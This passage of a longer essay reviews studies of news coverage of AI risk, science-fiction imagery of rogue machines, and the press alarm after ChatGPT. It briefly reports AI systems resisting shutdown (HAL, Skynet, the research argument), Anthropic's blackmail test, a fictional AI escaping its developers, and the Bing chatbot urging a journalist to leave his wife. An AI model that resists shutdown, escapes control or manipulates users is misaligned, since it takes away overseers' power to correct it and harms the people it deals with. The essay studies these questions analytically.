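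Even a content analysis with a perfect score cannot show whether the warnings it records are right. A newspaper that ran many stories about the dangers of asbestos in the 1960s would have been rated very negative, and it would have been correct. A count of articles also cannot show what readers come to believe. To measure that, researchers have to question the same people more than once, as a Dutch panel study has done. The count also covers only what the search could reach, usually written articles in English and often only those outside a paywall.

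### Before ChatGPT

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied thirty years of New York Times articles for a 2017 paper, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. According to Chuan and colleagues' summary, Fast and Horvitz found that coverage of AI rose steeply from 2009 and was optimistic overall, with more concern about harms in the later years.

The five-newspaper study found much the same balance. About 53 per cent of the articles mentioned at least one benefit of AI and 48 per cent at least one risk. More than a third were mainly about business, and 65 per cent quoted somebody from a company, while only 29 per cent quoted a scientist. Ethics was a minor subject, but its share of articles rose from 8 per cent in 2017 to 27 per cent in 2018.

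Chuan and colleagues also scored how specifically articles described each risk. The articles were fairly specific about misuse, job losses and invasions of privacy, more so than about any of the benefits, but vague about the threat to human existence and machines running out of control. Readers of these newspapers would therefore have occasionally seen researchers' conclusion that AI could threaten humanity, but rarely the reasoning behind it.

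*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 Reuters Institute factsheet by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. It found that industry supplied more of the sources than any other group and that coverage often amplified self-interested claims about what AI could do. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles dealt with new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the institute's announcement, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The factsheet, now eight years old, is the main evidence for the complaint that journalists amplify the industry's claims.

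Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, coded 208 articles published between July 2021 and June 2022 in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Benefits dominated in 46 per cent of the articles and costs in 37 per cent. The lead for benefits comes entirely from the Wall Street Journal, which published nearly half of the sample. In the other two newspapers combined, 50 articles stressed costs and 37 stressed benefits.

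Vicsek and colleagues also examined whether the people quoted had a stake in the product under discussion. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, whether company staff or university researchers developing the system, 71 per cent were mainly positive. Of those that quoted only outsiders, or nobody, 12 per cent were. This does not prove that the sources caused the tone, since a reporter with a critical story in mind will look for critical people. Some reporters also supplied the criticism themselves. In the New York Times, 38 per cent of the articles that quoted only people with a stake still stressed drawbacks, compared with 7 per cent in the Wall Street Journal.

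Very little of this coverage was excited about AI. Most articles contained neither grand promises nor talk of disappointment, and disappointment was the more common of the two. Grand promises tended to appear in one or two sentences near a quotation from someone in the industry. The drawback reporters mentioned most often, in 53 per cent of articles, was that AI did not work very well. Five of the 208 articles mentioned mass unemployment.

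### After ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, the Daily Mail, Fox News and the Times of India, rather than from the usual quality newspapers. They report in the abstract that media attention rose tenfold, but the monthly averages in their results rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it, a little over sixfold.

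They then ran software that labels each sentence by the kind of situation it describes. A sentence about a warning, for example, has somebody who warns and something to warn about. The share of articles with at least one label from a danger-related list rose modestly, from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, while the share of "warning" labels tripled. The number of articles containing such language grew between seven and eight times, mostly because there was so much more AI news. Readers in the spring of 2023 therefore had many more warnings to come across, even though the typical article had changed much less.

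Two annotators also read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. Before the launch, AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them, while in the rest it was fighting the danger or the sentence was neutral. After the launch, AI was the source in about two thirds. Fraud and other misuse explain much of the shift. Vague or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, to 28 per cent of the danger sentences by one annotator's count and 30.5 per cent by the other's.

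Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, looked only at headlines. They collected 671 from the British press between 1 January and 30 May 2023, with 38 in January and 195 in May. The largest group, 37 per cent, fell under a theme they named "impending danger", and 13 per cent described something good that AI could do. The "impending danger" theme included more than doomsday stories. One of their examples reports Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation", but another is about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk. They do not report checking whether two coders would sort the headlines the same way. Headlines can also be much more alarming than the articles below them, as in the blackmail stories.

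In a third study, João Magalhães of Manchester and Rik Smit of Groningen read AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, without counting how many articles took each tone. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes their main finding as a recurring belief that AI's impact is unavoidable but its course is still open. All three newspapers compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães rejects the claim that journalists systematically hyped AI, but he says that by treating the technology as inevitable they "have ended up serving the interests of Big Tech". On this reading, a frightening article can help a company as much as an admiring one, provided that both take the company's success for granted.

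In two studies, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos examined which dangers of AI the press reports. Both used freely available English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. In the six-country study, the leading subjects were deliberate misuse and a category combining social, economic and environmental harms, though their order varied by country. The combined category appeared in 25 per cent of the Israeli articles that reported a harm and 45 per cent of the South African ones.

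The team also sorted the American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and found differences in coverage. Misuse appeared in 43 per cent of the articles from right-wing outlets, whose concerns included governments using AI to suppress conservative views. Left-wing outlets wrote about AI that spreads far-right propaganda. Both covered the failures and limits of AI systems, but on the right this could mean the end of humankind and on the left a chatbot whose safeguards were easy to break, a difference that a single percentage for "AI safety" would have hidden.

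### Is there a special panic about AI?

If AI frightened journalists more than other subjects do, their stories about AI should be gloomier than their other stories. Most studies cannot test this because they collect only stories about AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) added a comparison group. The study searched 12 English-language news outlets from North America, China, India and the Middle East for articles published between January 2022 and 9 September 2024 that mentioned AI. It kept 12,924 articles, of which 8,924 were mainly about AI. The comparison group was the other 4,000, a thousand from each region, drawn from articles the study's filter had rejected because AI was not a central topic.

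Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, summarized the moral of each story in a sentence, reduced it to a few keywords, and labelled the story negative, neutral or positive. Keywords such as "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation" and "greed" were overrepresented for North American stories about AI, while "progress" and "cooperation" were underrepresented.

North American stories were more negative than those from the other three regions, by a similar margin for AI stories and comparison stories. In North America, 33.1 per cent of AI stories and 40.8 per cent of comparison stories were negative. In the other regions, the figures ranged from 12.8 to 14.7 per cent for AI stories and from 14.9 to 24.5 per cent for comparison stories. The gap was therefore about 18 to 20 percentage points for AI stories and about 16 to 26 points for comparison stories.

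Piper and Pearman also found that a North American story about AI was 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than a story from elsewhere. When they compared stories with the same sentiment, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn, so no single newspaper accounts for it. About two thirds of the regional difference in caution is therefore associated with a difference in negativity.

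The abstract attributes the pattern largely to a broader negativity in North American news. The numbers fit that explanation but do not quite establish it, because the models rated whether each story represented AI positively, negatively or neutrally, according to the appendix. If a story mentions AI only in passing, that rating may not reflect how gloomy the story is as a whole, so the 40.8 per cent figure may not measure general gloom. The adjustment has a related weakness, because a negative portrayal of AI is itself likely to give a story a cautionary moral, and adjusting for one removes part of the other almost by definition.

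The choice of newspapers also matters. One of the two Chinese titles is the state-run China Daily, whose positive coverage of a national priority is not a neutral baseline. The list of cautionary keywords includes "privacy", "fairness", "transparency" and "trust", so a story about a biased hiring program and a story about extinction both count as cautionary.

Anyone who claims that the American press is especially panicked about AI needs to show that it treats AI worse than other subjects, and the one study here with a comparison group found no sign of that. This result doesn't show that the press's caution about AI was unjustified, because a press that is critical of everything may still be right about some of it.

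### Hype and caution in the same newspapers

The table puts the studies side by side, in the order of the periods they cover.

| Study | Period | What the researchers examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | 2009 to 2018 | 399 articles, five US newspapers | 53% mention a benefit, 48% a risk; 65% quote a company |
| Reuters Institute | Eight months, published 2018 | Six UK outlets | Nearly 60% of articles concern industry products and initiatives |
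| University of Manchester | June 2020 to September 2023 | One newspaper each in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil | AI appears as inevitable, its course as open |
| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021 to June 2022 | 208 articles, three US newspapers | Benefits lead in 46%, costs in 37%; few grand promises |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | January 2022 to October 2024 | 42,853 articles, of which 16,312 report a harm | Half of those report societal risks, 7% existential ones |
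| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | January 2022 to October 2024 | 12,385 articles that report a harm | Priorities differ by country and by politics |
| Piper and Pearman | January 2022 to September 2024 | 12,924 articles, 12 outlets | North America is more cautious, but also more negative on other subjects |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | May 2022 to May 2023 | 5,846 articles, 18 free news sites | Danger language rises from 38% to 45% of articles |
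| Roe and Perkins | January to May 2023 | 671 UK headlines | 37% announce some impending danger |

Differences in date explain much of the conflict between the claims that the press hypes AI and that it is cautious. Most of the evidence that industry leads the coverage comes from before 2019, while most of the evidence that the coverage is full of warnings comes from after November 2022. In the three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied, the yearly number of AI articles peaked in 2019, fell, and then rose sharply in 2023, so the critical coverage of 2021 and 2022 appeared during a lull.

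A study's findings can also depend on which outlets it covers. In 2021, AI coverage was mostly favourable in the Wall Street Journal and mostly unfavourable in the Washington Post. Headlines are more alarming than whole articles. The newspapers that researchers usually study are not the most visited free news sites.

Most of the remaining differences between the studies come from how they define hype. Vicsek and colleagues count coverage as hype only if it uses grandly positive language and the amount of coverage rises. By that definition, a front page predicting the end of humanity is not hype, even if the evidence for the prediction is thin. Roe and Perkins criticize sensationalism, by which they mean exaggerated danger. If hype includes inflated claims "for good or ill", both teams are studying it, but neither measured whether the claims went beyond the evidence. None of the codebooks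 in these studies includes a step for checking claims against the research.

Both complaints can be true of the same article, because a reporter can take the subject from a company's announcement, quote its chief executive and still warn readers about the product. There is decent evidence that industry sets the subject of coverage, at least for the years up to 2022, but much less that reporters themselves write too enthusiastically about AI.

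### How much of the coverage concerns existential risk

In their study of 27 countries, Allaham and colleagues found existential risks in 7.24 per cent of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm from AI. Societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception appeared in 50.6 per cent, and violations of law and rights, such as invasions of privacy and discrimination, in 32.9 per cent. Environmental damage was the least common of the six groups, at 1.86 per cent. Theirs is the only study to give a percentage for existential risks, although critics of the warnings often say that talk of extinction has taken over AI news.

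The 7.24 per cent is a share of the articles that reported a harm. Most of the 42,853 articles about AI in the sample reported none, so the figure comes to roughly 1,180 articles, or a little under 3 per cent of the full sample. Europe and the Middle East had the highest share, at 9 per cent of articles that reported a harm, compared with 6.7 per cent in North America. Right-wing outlets raised the subject somewhat more often than left-wing ones, at 9.1 against 6.8 per cent.

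These numbers are approximate because they come from the classifier with the overall score of 0.60. The category is also broader than extinction, since it includes loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict. The broader definition should make the share larger, so a strict count would give even less support to the claim that extinction dominates coverage. Older studies that address the subject have similar findings. Vicsek and colleagues found the threat to humanity in only a few of their 208 articles, and words such as "superintelligence" were almost absent.

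A small share of articles can still attract a large share of the attention, but all of these counts treat a front-page splash and a paragraph in the business section as one article each. The 7.24 per cent figure is also an average over 34 months, so it could hide a few weeks of heavy coverage of extinction risk. Roe and Perkins stopped collecting on 30 May 2023, the day hundreds of researchers and executives signed a public statement about the risk of extinction, and Ryazanov and colleagues stopped one day later, so neither study shows how the press covered the statement.

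None of these samples runs past October 2024, even in the two papers published in 2026, so judgements about more recent coverage rest on impressions. *The AI stories we tell* (2026) reports, for instance, that speakers at a Reuters Institute event in March 2026 still saw serious gaps in how journalists explain and investigate AI. The samples end too early to show whether the share of stories about extinction rose in September 2026, or by how much.

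## Science fiction as a source of images and a reason for dismissal

The studies of AI news counted words, and most left out the pictures above the articles. They also did not cover which stories readers already knew. Many people see dangerous machines in films long before they read about one in a newspaper, and critics use this against warnings about AI risk. Marx wrote in September 2026 that a superintelligence turning on its creators does sound like the plot of a science fiction blockbuster, and that people should therefore treat the industry's warnings with some caution.

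### The stock of stories

The oldest artificial beings in Western literature mostly work as intended. In Homer's *Iliad*, golden attendants with minds and voices serve the smith god Hephaestus. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) describes Talos, a bronze giant who patrols Crete and throws boulders at invaders. In later stories, the makers get into trouble. Medieval rumour held that the scholar Roger Bacon had built a bronze head that could answer any question, and the tales about such heads end in mishaps and the head being destroyed. Present-day comparisons rely mainly on five modern works.

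| Work | What threatens people | Why it turns on them | What the research argument has in common with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley, *Frankenstein* (1818) | A living creature that a student makes in his laboratory | Its maker abandons it, and it wants revenge | A maker loses control of what he has made |
| Samuel Butler, *Erewhon* (1872) | Machines in general | They never do; a scholar argues that machines evolve faster than people, and the Erewhonians destroy theirs as a precaution | Machines improve quickly while people come to depend on them |
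| Karel Čapek, *R.U.R.* (1920) | Artificial workers of living matter | A scientist makes them more like people, and they come to hate their masters | People rely on workers they can no longer control |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship | The crew plan to disconnect it, and it puts the mission first | A system resists shutdown because it has a goal to finish |
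| The *Terminator* films (from 1984) | Skynet, a military computer network, and the robots it builds | It becomes self-aware and treats all people as a threat | A system defends itself when its operators try to switch it off |

In most of these stories the machine has a grudge, a moment of awakening or a body, none of which the research argument requires. Storytellers include them mostly for reasons of craft. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* draws on four workshops that the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, held with a Cambridge research centre in 2017 and 2018 for more than 150 people, including AI researchers, film scholars and journalists. Participants pointed out that film and television need bodies on the screen, and that audiences sympathise easily with a robot played by a human actor. People also take themselves as the model of an intelligent being,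 and they imagine a machine that does a servant's work as looking like a servant. Conflict holds an audience better than a perfect world does. The workshops collected expert opinion, mostly about Britain and the rest of the English-speaking West, so they are better evidence of what the stories contain than of how they affect people.

According to the research argument, an AI needs only ability and a wrong goal to be dangerous. A chess program has no body and hates nobody, but it beats nearly everyone because it finds better moves. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would likewise harm people only because they were in its way.

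By that standard *2001* comes closest. HAL is a voice and a camera lens, and it tells the last surviving astronaut that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. In Arthur C. Clarke's novels, HAL breaks down because its designers built it to report accurately and its superiors then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew. An alignment researcher would recognise that as a badly specified goal. Even so, HAL says in the film that it is afraid while the astronaut pulls out its memory.

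Critics who have the films in mind sometimes argue against the films rather than the researchers' claims. City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence?* attributes to Nick Bostrom the belief that intelligent machines will be "hostile to us", and then mocks his example of a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. But the example shows how a machine could do harm by pursuing its goal without being hostile to anyone. City AM also calls the scenario very early science fiction, straight out of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", Goethe's poem of 1797 about an apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. The comparison is a good one, because the broom bears no malice either. Norbert Wiener made the same comparison when he warned about machines that do exactly what people tell them.

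TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* makes fun of politicians who wake up sweating over half-remembered films, and part of it shows the same confusion. Its main objection is that AI cannot decide to wipe out humanity because it "lacks a mind". If that means consciousness, the column repeats Bode's mistake about sentience. The column also claims that language models cannot reason and have no model of the world. This separate objection is relevant because it denies that the systems have the ability the argument requires, and anyone can check it against what current systems do.

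### Influence in both directions

Some of the people who shaped the modern warnings read or wrote science fiction. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control in the way Butler had mentioned in *Erewhon*. I. J. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on the computers in *2001*, and Vernor Vinge was a novelist. One researcher at the Royal Society's workshops presented interviews suggesting that science fiction significantly influences people who work in AI, although nobody had yet measured this in a large survey.

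Researchers also write their own stories. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give several chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to an invented AI system that escapes its developers, and *AI 2027* presents its forecast as a narrative. A story shows how one event might lead to the next, which a probability cannot do, but it also makes the warning look even more like a film.

Science fiction may now also influence AI systems through their training data. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* (2019), a member of the AI narratives project argued that more varied stories could "feed back into the research", and into the language and data that go into AI systems. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including stories about machines that deceive their makers to avoid being switched off. Sceptics of Anthropic's blackmail test drew on this when they argued that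 the model was only continuing a familiar story. If they are right, such stories may be one cause of the behaviour they describe.

The fear did not necessarily begin in the cinema. According to Oxford University Press (2018), when the first electronic computers appeared, British newspapers predicted lost jobs and even extinction, with humans as "victims of their own brain products". When a pilot model of Turing's ACE computer went on public display, more than thirty years before the first *Terminator* film, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb".

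The history gives sceptics a fair point, because researchers' conviction that machines will take over is weaker evidence if it comes partly from the novels they grew up on. The point has much less force against an argument that a reader can follow step by step, such as Wiener's, whose merits do not depend on what he read.

### What the films do to opinions

A takeover is only one of the fears that the stories contain. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for much longer lives and fear losing their identity. They hope for a life without work and fear becoming redundant. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires and fear that people will then stop needing one another. Finally, they hope for greater power and security and fear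 that machines will enslave or destroy humanity. Control separates each hope from its fear. An analysis of film subtitles, presented at the Royal Society's first workshop, also found that control, or the loss of it, recurs in films about AI.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether science fiction films change people's minds about the proposal to ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Supporters of a ban call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of borrowing from films to frighten the public. Young and Carpenter summarized the experiment on the political science site Good Authority.

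Researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which hit films and series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered them afterwards. The researchers also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" changed the answers.

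Neither the phrase nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if the film questions came first, but this held only for the most devoted viewers. When people explained their views in their own words, most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons, and only a few mentioned science fiction.

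The experiment did not randomly assign people to watch robot films, so those who watch many may have opposed the weapons for some other reason. The evidence for the reminder's effect is better because the order of the questions was random, but that effect comes from a small part of the sample and could more easily be chance. The experiment also concerned weapons that governments were already discussing, so it does not show whether *The Terminator* makes people believe in human extinction.

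This result weakens the claim that a frightening label is enough to create public fear. After an earlier survey with a similar result, Carpenter concluded that campaigners were channelling popular concern about autonomous weapons, "not manufacturing it", although she thought the label did affect media coverage. Other kinds of context can change opinion. Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), another researcher's reply to Carpenter, reports that public support rose when the survey presented the weapons as more necessary.

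Fiction can also make a machine less strange. In an experiment by the psychologist Markus Appel and his co-authors, some participants watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role, and others watched a different film. Those who saw the robot film afterwards had a clearer idea of what humanoid robots were. The researchers argue that science fiction gives meaning to technologies that people would otherwise find disconcerting.

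In a more recent study, *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students at universities in Budapest, none of them in science or engineering, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student really expected. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." The students readily described uprisings and machine dictatorships for the bad future, but their ideas for the good one were mostly limited to smart homes and robots that wash the dishes.

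The students did not expect the films to come true, however. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. The rest thought it contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it, and they typically put anything so extreme 100 to 200 years away. The second group, who had used ChatGPT and similar tools, relied less on films and talked more about misinformation and jobs. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble film plots. A study of 60 students in one city cannot establish how common this is, but the interpretation fits the students' tendency to accept a danger and place it at least a century away.

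### Terminator stills in the news

The Royal Society's participants described the Terminator as the "image of choice" for many British news outlets in discussions of AI safety. The image is usually the robot's metal skull with red eyes, which is easier to photograph than a computer network but is the least relevant part of the story. In the second film, Skynet's operators panic at how fast it is learning and try to shut it down, and it fights back. That scene at least resembles the argument that an AI system might resist being shut down.

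Researchers have complained for years about science-fiction images in media coverage of AI. In LSE's *We need better AI imagery for better science communication* (2022), a researcher describes pictures of a robot uprising, most often of the Terminator, as a distraction that distorts public perception. AIhub's *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (2024) gives examples of white or metallic humanoids marching in ranks or pressing nuclear buttons, and finds that the phrase "killer robots", which academics also use, seems to encourage such pictures. AI Snake Oil's *Generative AI models generate AI hype* objects that most articles illustrated with robots are about software that finds patterns in data, and that the pictures make a tool look as if it has a will of its own.

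Even some articles that call for calm illustrate AI with images from science fiction. Gaskell (2019) reported on the Royal Society's findings and hoped for "a slightly more realistic narrative", but put a picture adapted from *Terminator 3* at the top of the article.

An Oxford researcher explains in the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* that picture editors use science-fiction images of AI partly because newsrooms depend on stock photo libraries, which offer little besides blue brains, cyborgs and robots touching screens of code. These pictures have barely changed in ten to 25 years, although the technology has. Better Images of AI (2023), a guide for people who choose or make pictures of AI, tries to address this shortage of alternatives.

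Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, used software to sort pictures from articles collected by the website AITopics, and robots were the most common type. In six German quality newspapers and magazines, by contrast, the pictures with AI articles mostly showed people. Robots made up 16 per cent of the things pictured in 2019 and 7 per cent in the year from November 2022, and they usually illustrated articles that had something to do with robotics. This pattern may not hold for stories about danger. *Robots and Code*, a study of selected articles on AI risks in the German quality press in 2024, describes a continuing use of robots, androids and streams of code as illustrations. If robots are disappearing from ordinary technology reporting but not from articles about risk, readers will associate the warnings with films even more closely than before.

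### "It sounds like science fiction"

In 1914 H. G. Wells published a novel about atomic bombs. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the following year. Wells had also written about a Martian invasion and a time machine. All three ideas were science fiction, but only the atomic bomb became real. Their origin in novels didn't help show which of them were possible. A physicist could have begun to judge that by asking what each would require.

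Resemblance to science fiction is as poor a reason to accept a warning about AI as to dismiss one, since a real event that looks like a scene from a film is no more likely to end as the film does. The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* began its comment on the alarm of September 2026 by remarking that reality had almost caught up with the dystopias of science fiction.

A better reason to be wary of warnings told as stories is that vivid detail makes an event seem likelier, even though every added detail makes it less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second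 group gave the higher estimate, although its scenario was a special case of the first group's. A detailed account of how an AI system escapes and seizes power can have the same effect, whether a screenwriter or a researcher wrote it. The particular sequence of events deserves less confidence than the general claim it illustrates. The Budapest interviews suggest a limit to the effect, since those students pictured disaster very easily and still did not expect it soon.

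Calling a claim science fiction is also a form of boundary work, and it lets the speaker dismiss the claim without examining it. Academics do this to one another. *Beyond Apocalyptic Shorthand and Motivational Tools* argues that political scientists treat science fiction mainly as a sign of danger, one that signals illogic and apocalyptic calamity, among other things. Writers in the press use the word "fantasies" in the same way. Ball uses it in his headline, and Marcus (2026) complains of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*.

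Such labels often accompany arguments that do not need them. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) calls a warning of existential risk in Anthropic's leaked share prospectus "science-fictional". Its main argument, which does not depend on that label, is that people are to blame for the recent hacking episodes because they switched off the safeguards or stopped watching before each one. That may be right about the blame, but it is less comforting about the risk, because people switching off safeguards is one way control could fail. Marcus also offers something more useful than a label when he separates what Jacob Coxon was in a position to know about opinion inside the AI companies from what was speculative or outside his expertise.

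Safety researchers also distinguish their warnings from science fiction. In a 2014 newspaper article prompted by the release of the film *Transcendence*, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction could be a historic mistake. Yudkowsky complained in a 2007 essay that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, people usually responded by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He called reasoning from such films a fallacy, since screenwriters choose events for their entertainment value rather than their probability.

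He was right about the fallacy, but it also applies to his own side's stories. Keeping a distance from the films protects researchers from ridicule, but it can also hide a similarity. A researcher who tells a reporter that the problem is nothing like *The Terminator* is right about the robots, but the film and the research argument both describe a machine that resists being shut down.

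## The alarm that followed ChatGPT

For decades, most people encountered the idea of dangerous AI in novels and films. In the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, front-page stories carried warnings about it from Turing Award winners and company heads. In February 2025, the American vice-president told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. An alarm cycle is a burst of coverage like this one, from its trigger through its peak and the counter-reaction until it fades.

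Fifty years before ChatGPT, the American economist Downs (1972) argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* that the public's sense of crisis "does not reflect changes in real conditions as much as" a regular pattern of rising interest followed by boredom. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints his description of its five stages.

1. In the pre-problem stage, something is badly wrong and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
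2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm follow a dramatic event. People suddenly notice the problem and feel sure that society can solve it soon.
3. People then realise the cost of progress. A solution would take money and sacrifice, partly because the arrangements that cause the problem also benefit a great many people.
4. Interest gradually declines. Some people are discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a newer issue takes over.
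5. In the post-problem stage the issue returns to the news only now and then, but the institutions that people set up at the height of the alarm usually survive.

Downs thought an issue was likely to go through this cycle if it hurt a minority, came from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful few, and was dull once the dramatic events stopped. His examples were poverty, racism and bad public transport. AI risk clearly shares only the second trait, since companies and their customers profit from the technology. Extinction would affect everyone, and the subject is hardly dull. But television has nothing to film, and Downs noted that interest in America's racial problems fell sharply once riots disappeared from the nightly news.

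### Early headlines, 2014 to 2022

On 24 October 2014, Elon Musk answered an audience question at an aerospace event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Live Science, *Elon Musk*, 2014). Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published his answer at length in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*. Musk said that if he "had to guess" at the biggest existential threat, it was probably AI, and that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. He then compared developers to the man in the story who is sure he can control the demon he summons. Three days later, Kedmey (2014) put the demon in the headline of *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* and reported that Musk had warned "in no uncertain terms", although Musk had presented his answer as a guess.

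Stephen Hawking's warning that December also began with a question about something else. The BBC had asked the physicist about an upgrade to the system that let him speak, which used a basic form of AI. He replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* added that others were less gloomy. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) compared the scenario to the *Terminator* films in its second sentence. It also quoted Hawking's remark that existing, primitive forms of AI had proved very useful.

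These headlines did not start a lasting public debate. On 8 June 2023, Brigitte Nerlich of the University of Nottingham searched a newspaper database for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". The search found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, but only about 200 in British newspapers since 2007, or roughly one a month across the entire British press (Nerlich, 2023, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*). The true number is higher because the search missed articles that used other words, such as "threat to humanity". Nerlich also saw a clear rise in the English-language total from about 2017, five years before ChatGPT.

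In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told the Washington Post that the company's unreleased language model LaMDA was sentient. He published conversations in which the program produced sentences about a deep fear of being turned off. Google put him on leave, said the evidence did not support his claim, and dismissed him in July. Most researchers agreed with the company, because a program trained on human writing can produce such sentences whether or not it feels anything. Lemoine's claim was about consciousness rather than danger, but it left newspaper readers with the image of an insider at a large laboratory reporting that a machine was afraid of being switched off.

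In the years before ChatGPT, a few experts were alarmed and hardly anyone else was, which fits Downs's first stage. Downs also remarked that conditions are usually far worse in this stage than when the public takes notice, but this does not fit AI. AI systems were much weaker in 2014 than in 2023, and they kept improving after the headlines faded.

### Six months of alarm

ChatGPT had more than a million users within days, but online news coverage picked up only in January and February 2023, according to a Columbia Journalism Review count of online articles and television reports. In those weeks BuzzFeed announced that it would use ChatGPT to produce content, Microsoft built a chatbot into its search engine Bing, and Google announced a rival called Bard. At about the same time, television stations began to report on chatbots almost daily, led by the business channel CNBC. The rush of coverage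 therefore started with company announcements, before the famous warnings were made.

In mid-February, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked for about two hours with the Bing chatbot, whose internal code name was Sydney. He asked it about its "shadow self", a term from Jungian psychology. The chatbot produced text about wanting to be free and alive, declared that it loved him, and urged him to leave his wife. The newspaper printed the transcript under the headline "Bing's A.I. Chat: 'I Want to Be Alive.'" Roose acknowledged that he had pushed the system well beyond ordinary use, and Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations. In Columbia Journalism Review, Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society objected to stories that attribute thinking and knowing to a tool. Her objection is fair, but the episode also supports a less dramatic worry, which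 doesn't depend on the chatbot having feelings, that a very large company had released a product without knowing how it would behave.

OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, on 14 March. In an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute called on all laboratories to stop training anything "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. It asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda, should automate away all jobs, should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or should risk losing control of civilisation. Most critics of the safety movement also took the first two dangers, propaganda and job losses, seriously.

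The letter said it was not asking for a pause on AI development in general. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* nevertheless described it as a call for "an immediate halt to AI development", though the article also noted that the letter covered disinformation and jobs.

More than a thousand people signed the letter calling for a pause at first, and eventually over 30,000 did. They included Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Gary Marcus, who does not expect extinction. Other well-known people did not sign, for different reasons. Yann LeCun, whose name somebody had added without his consent, rejected the premise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Geoffrey Hinton still worked for Google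 and did not want to criticise companies in public until he had left.

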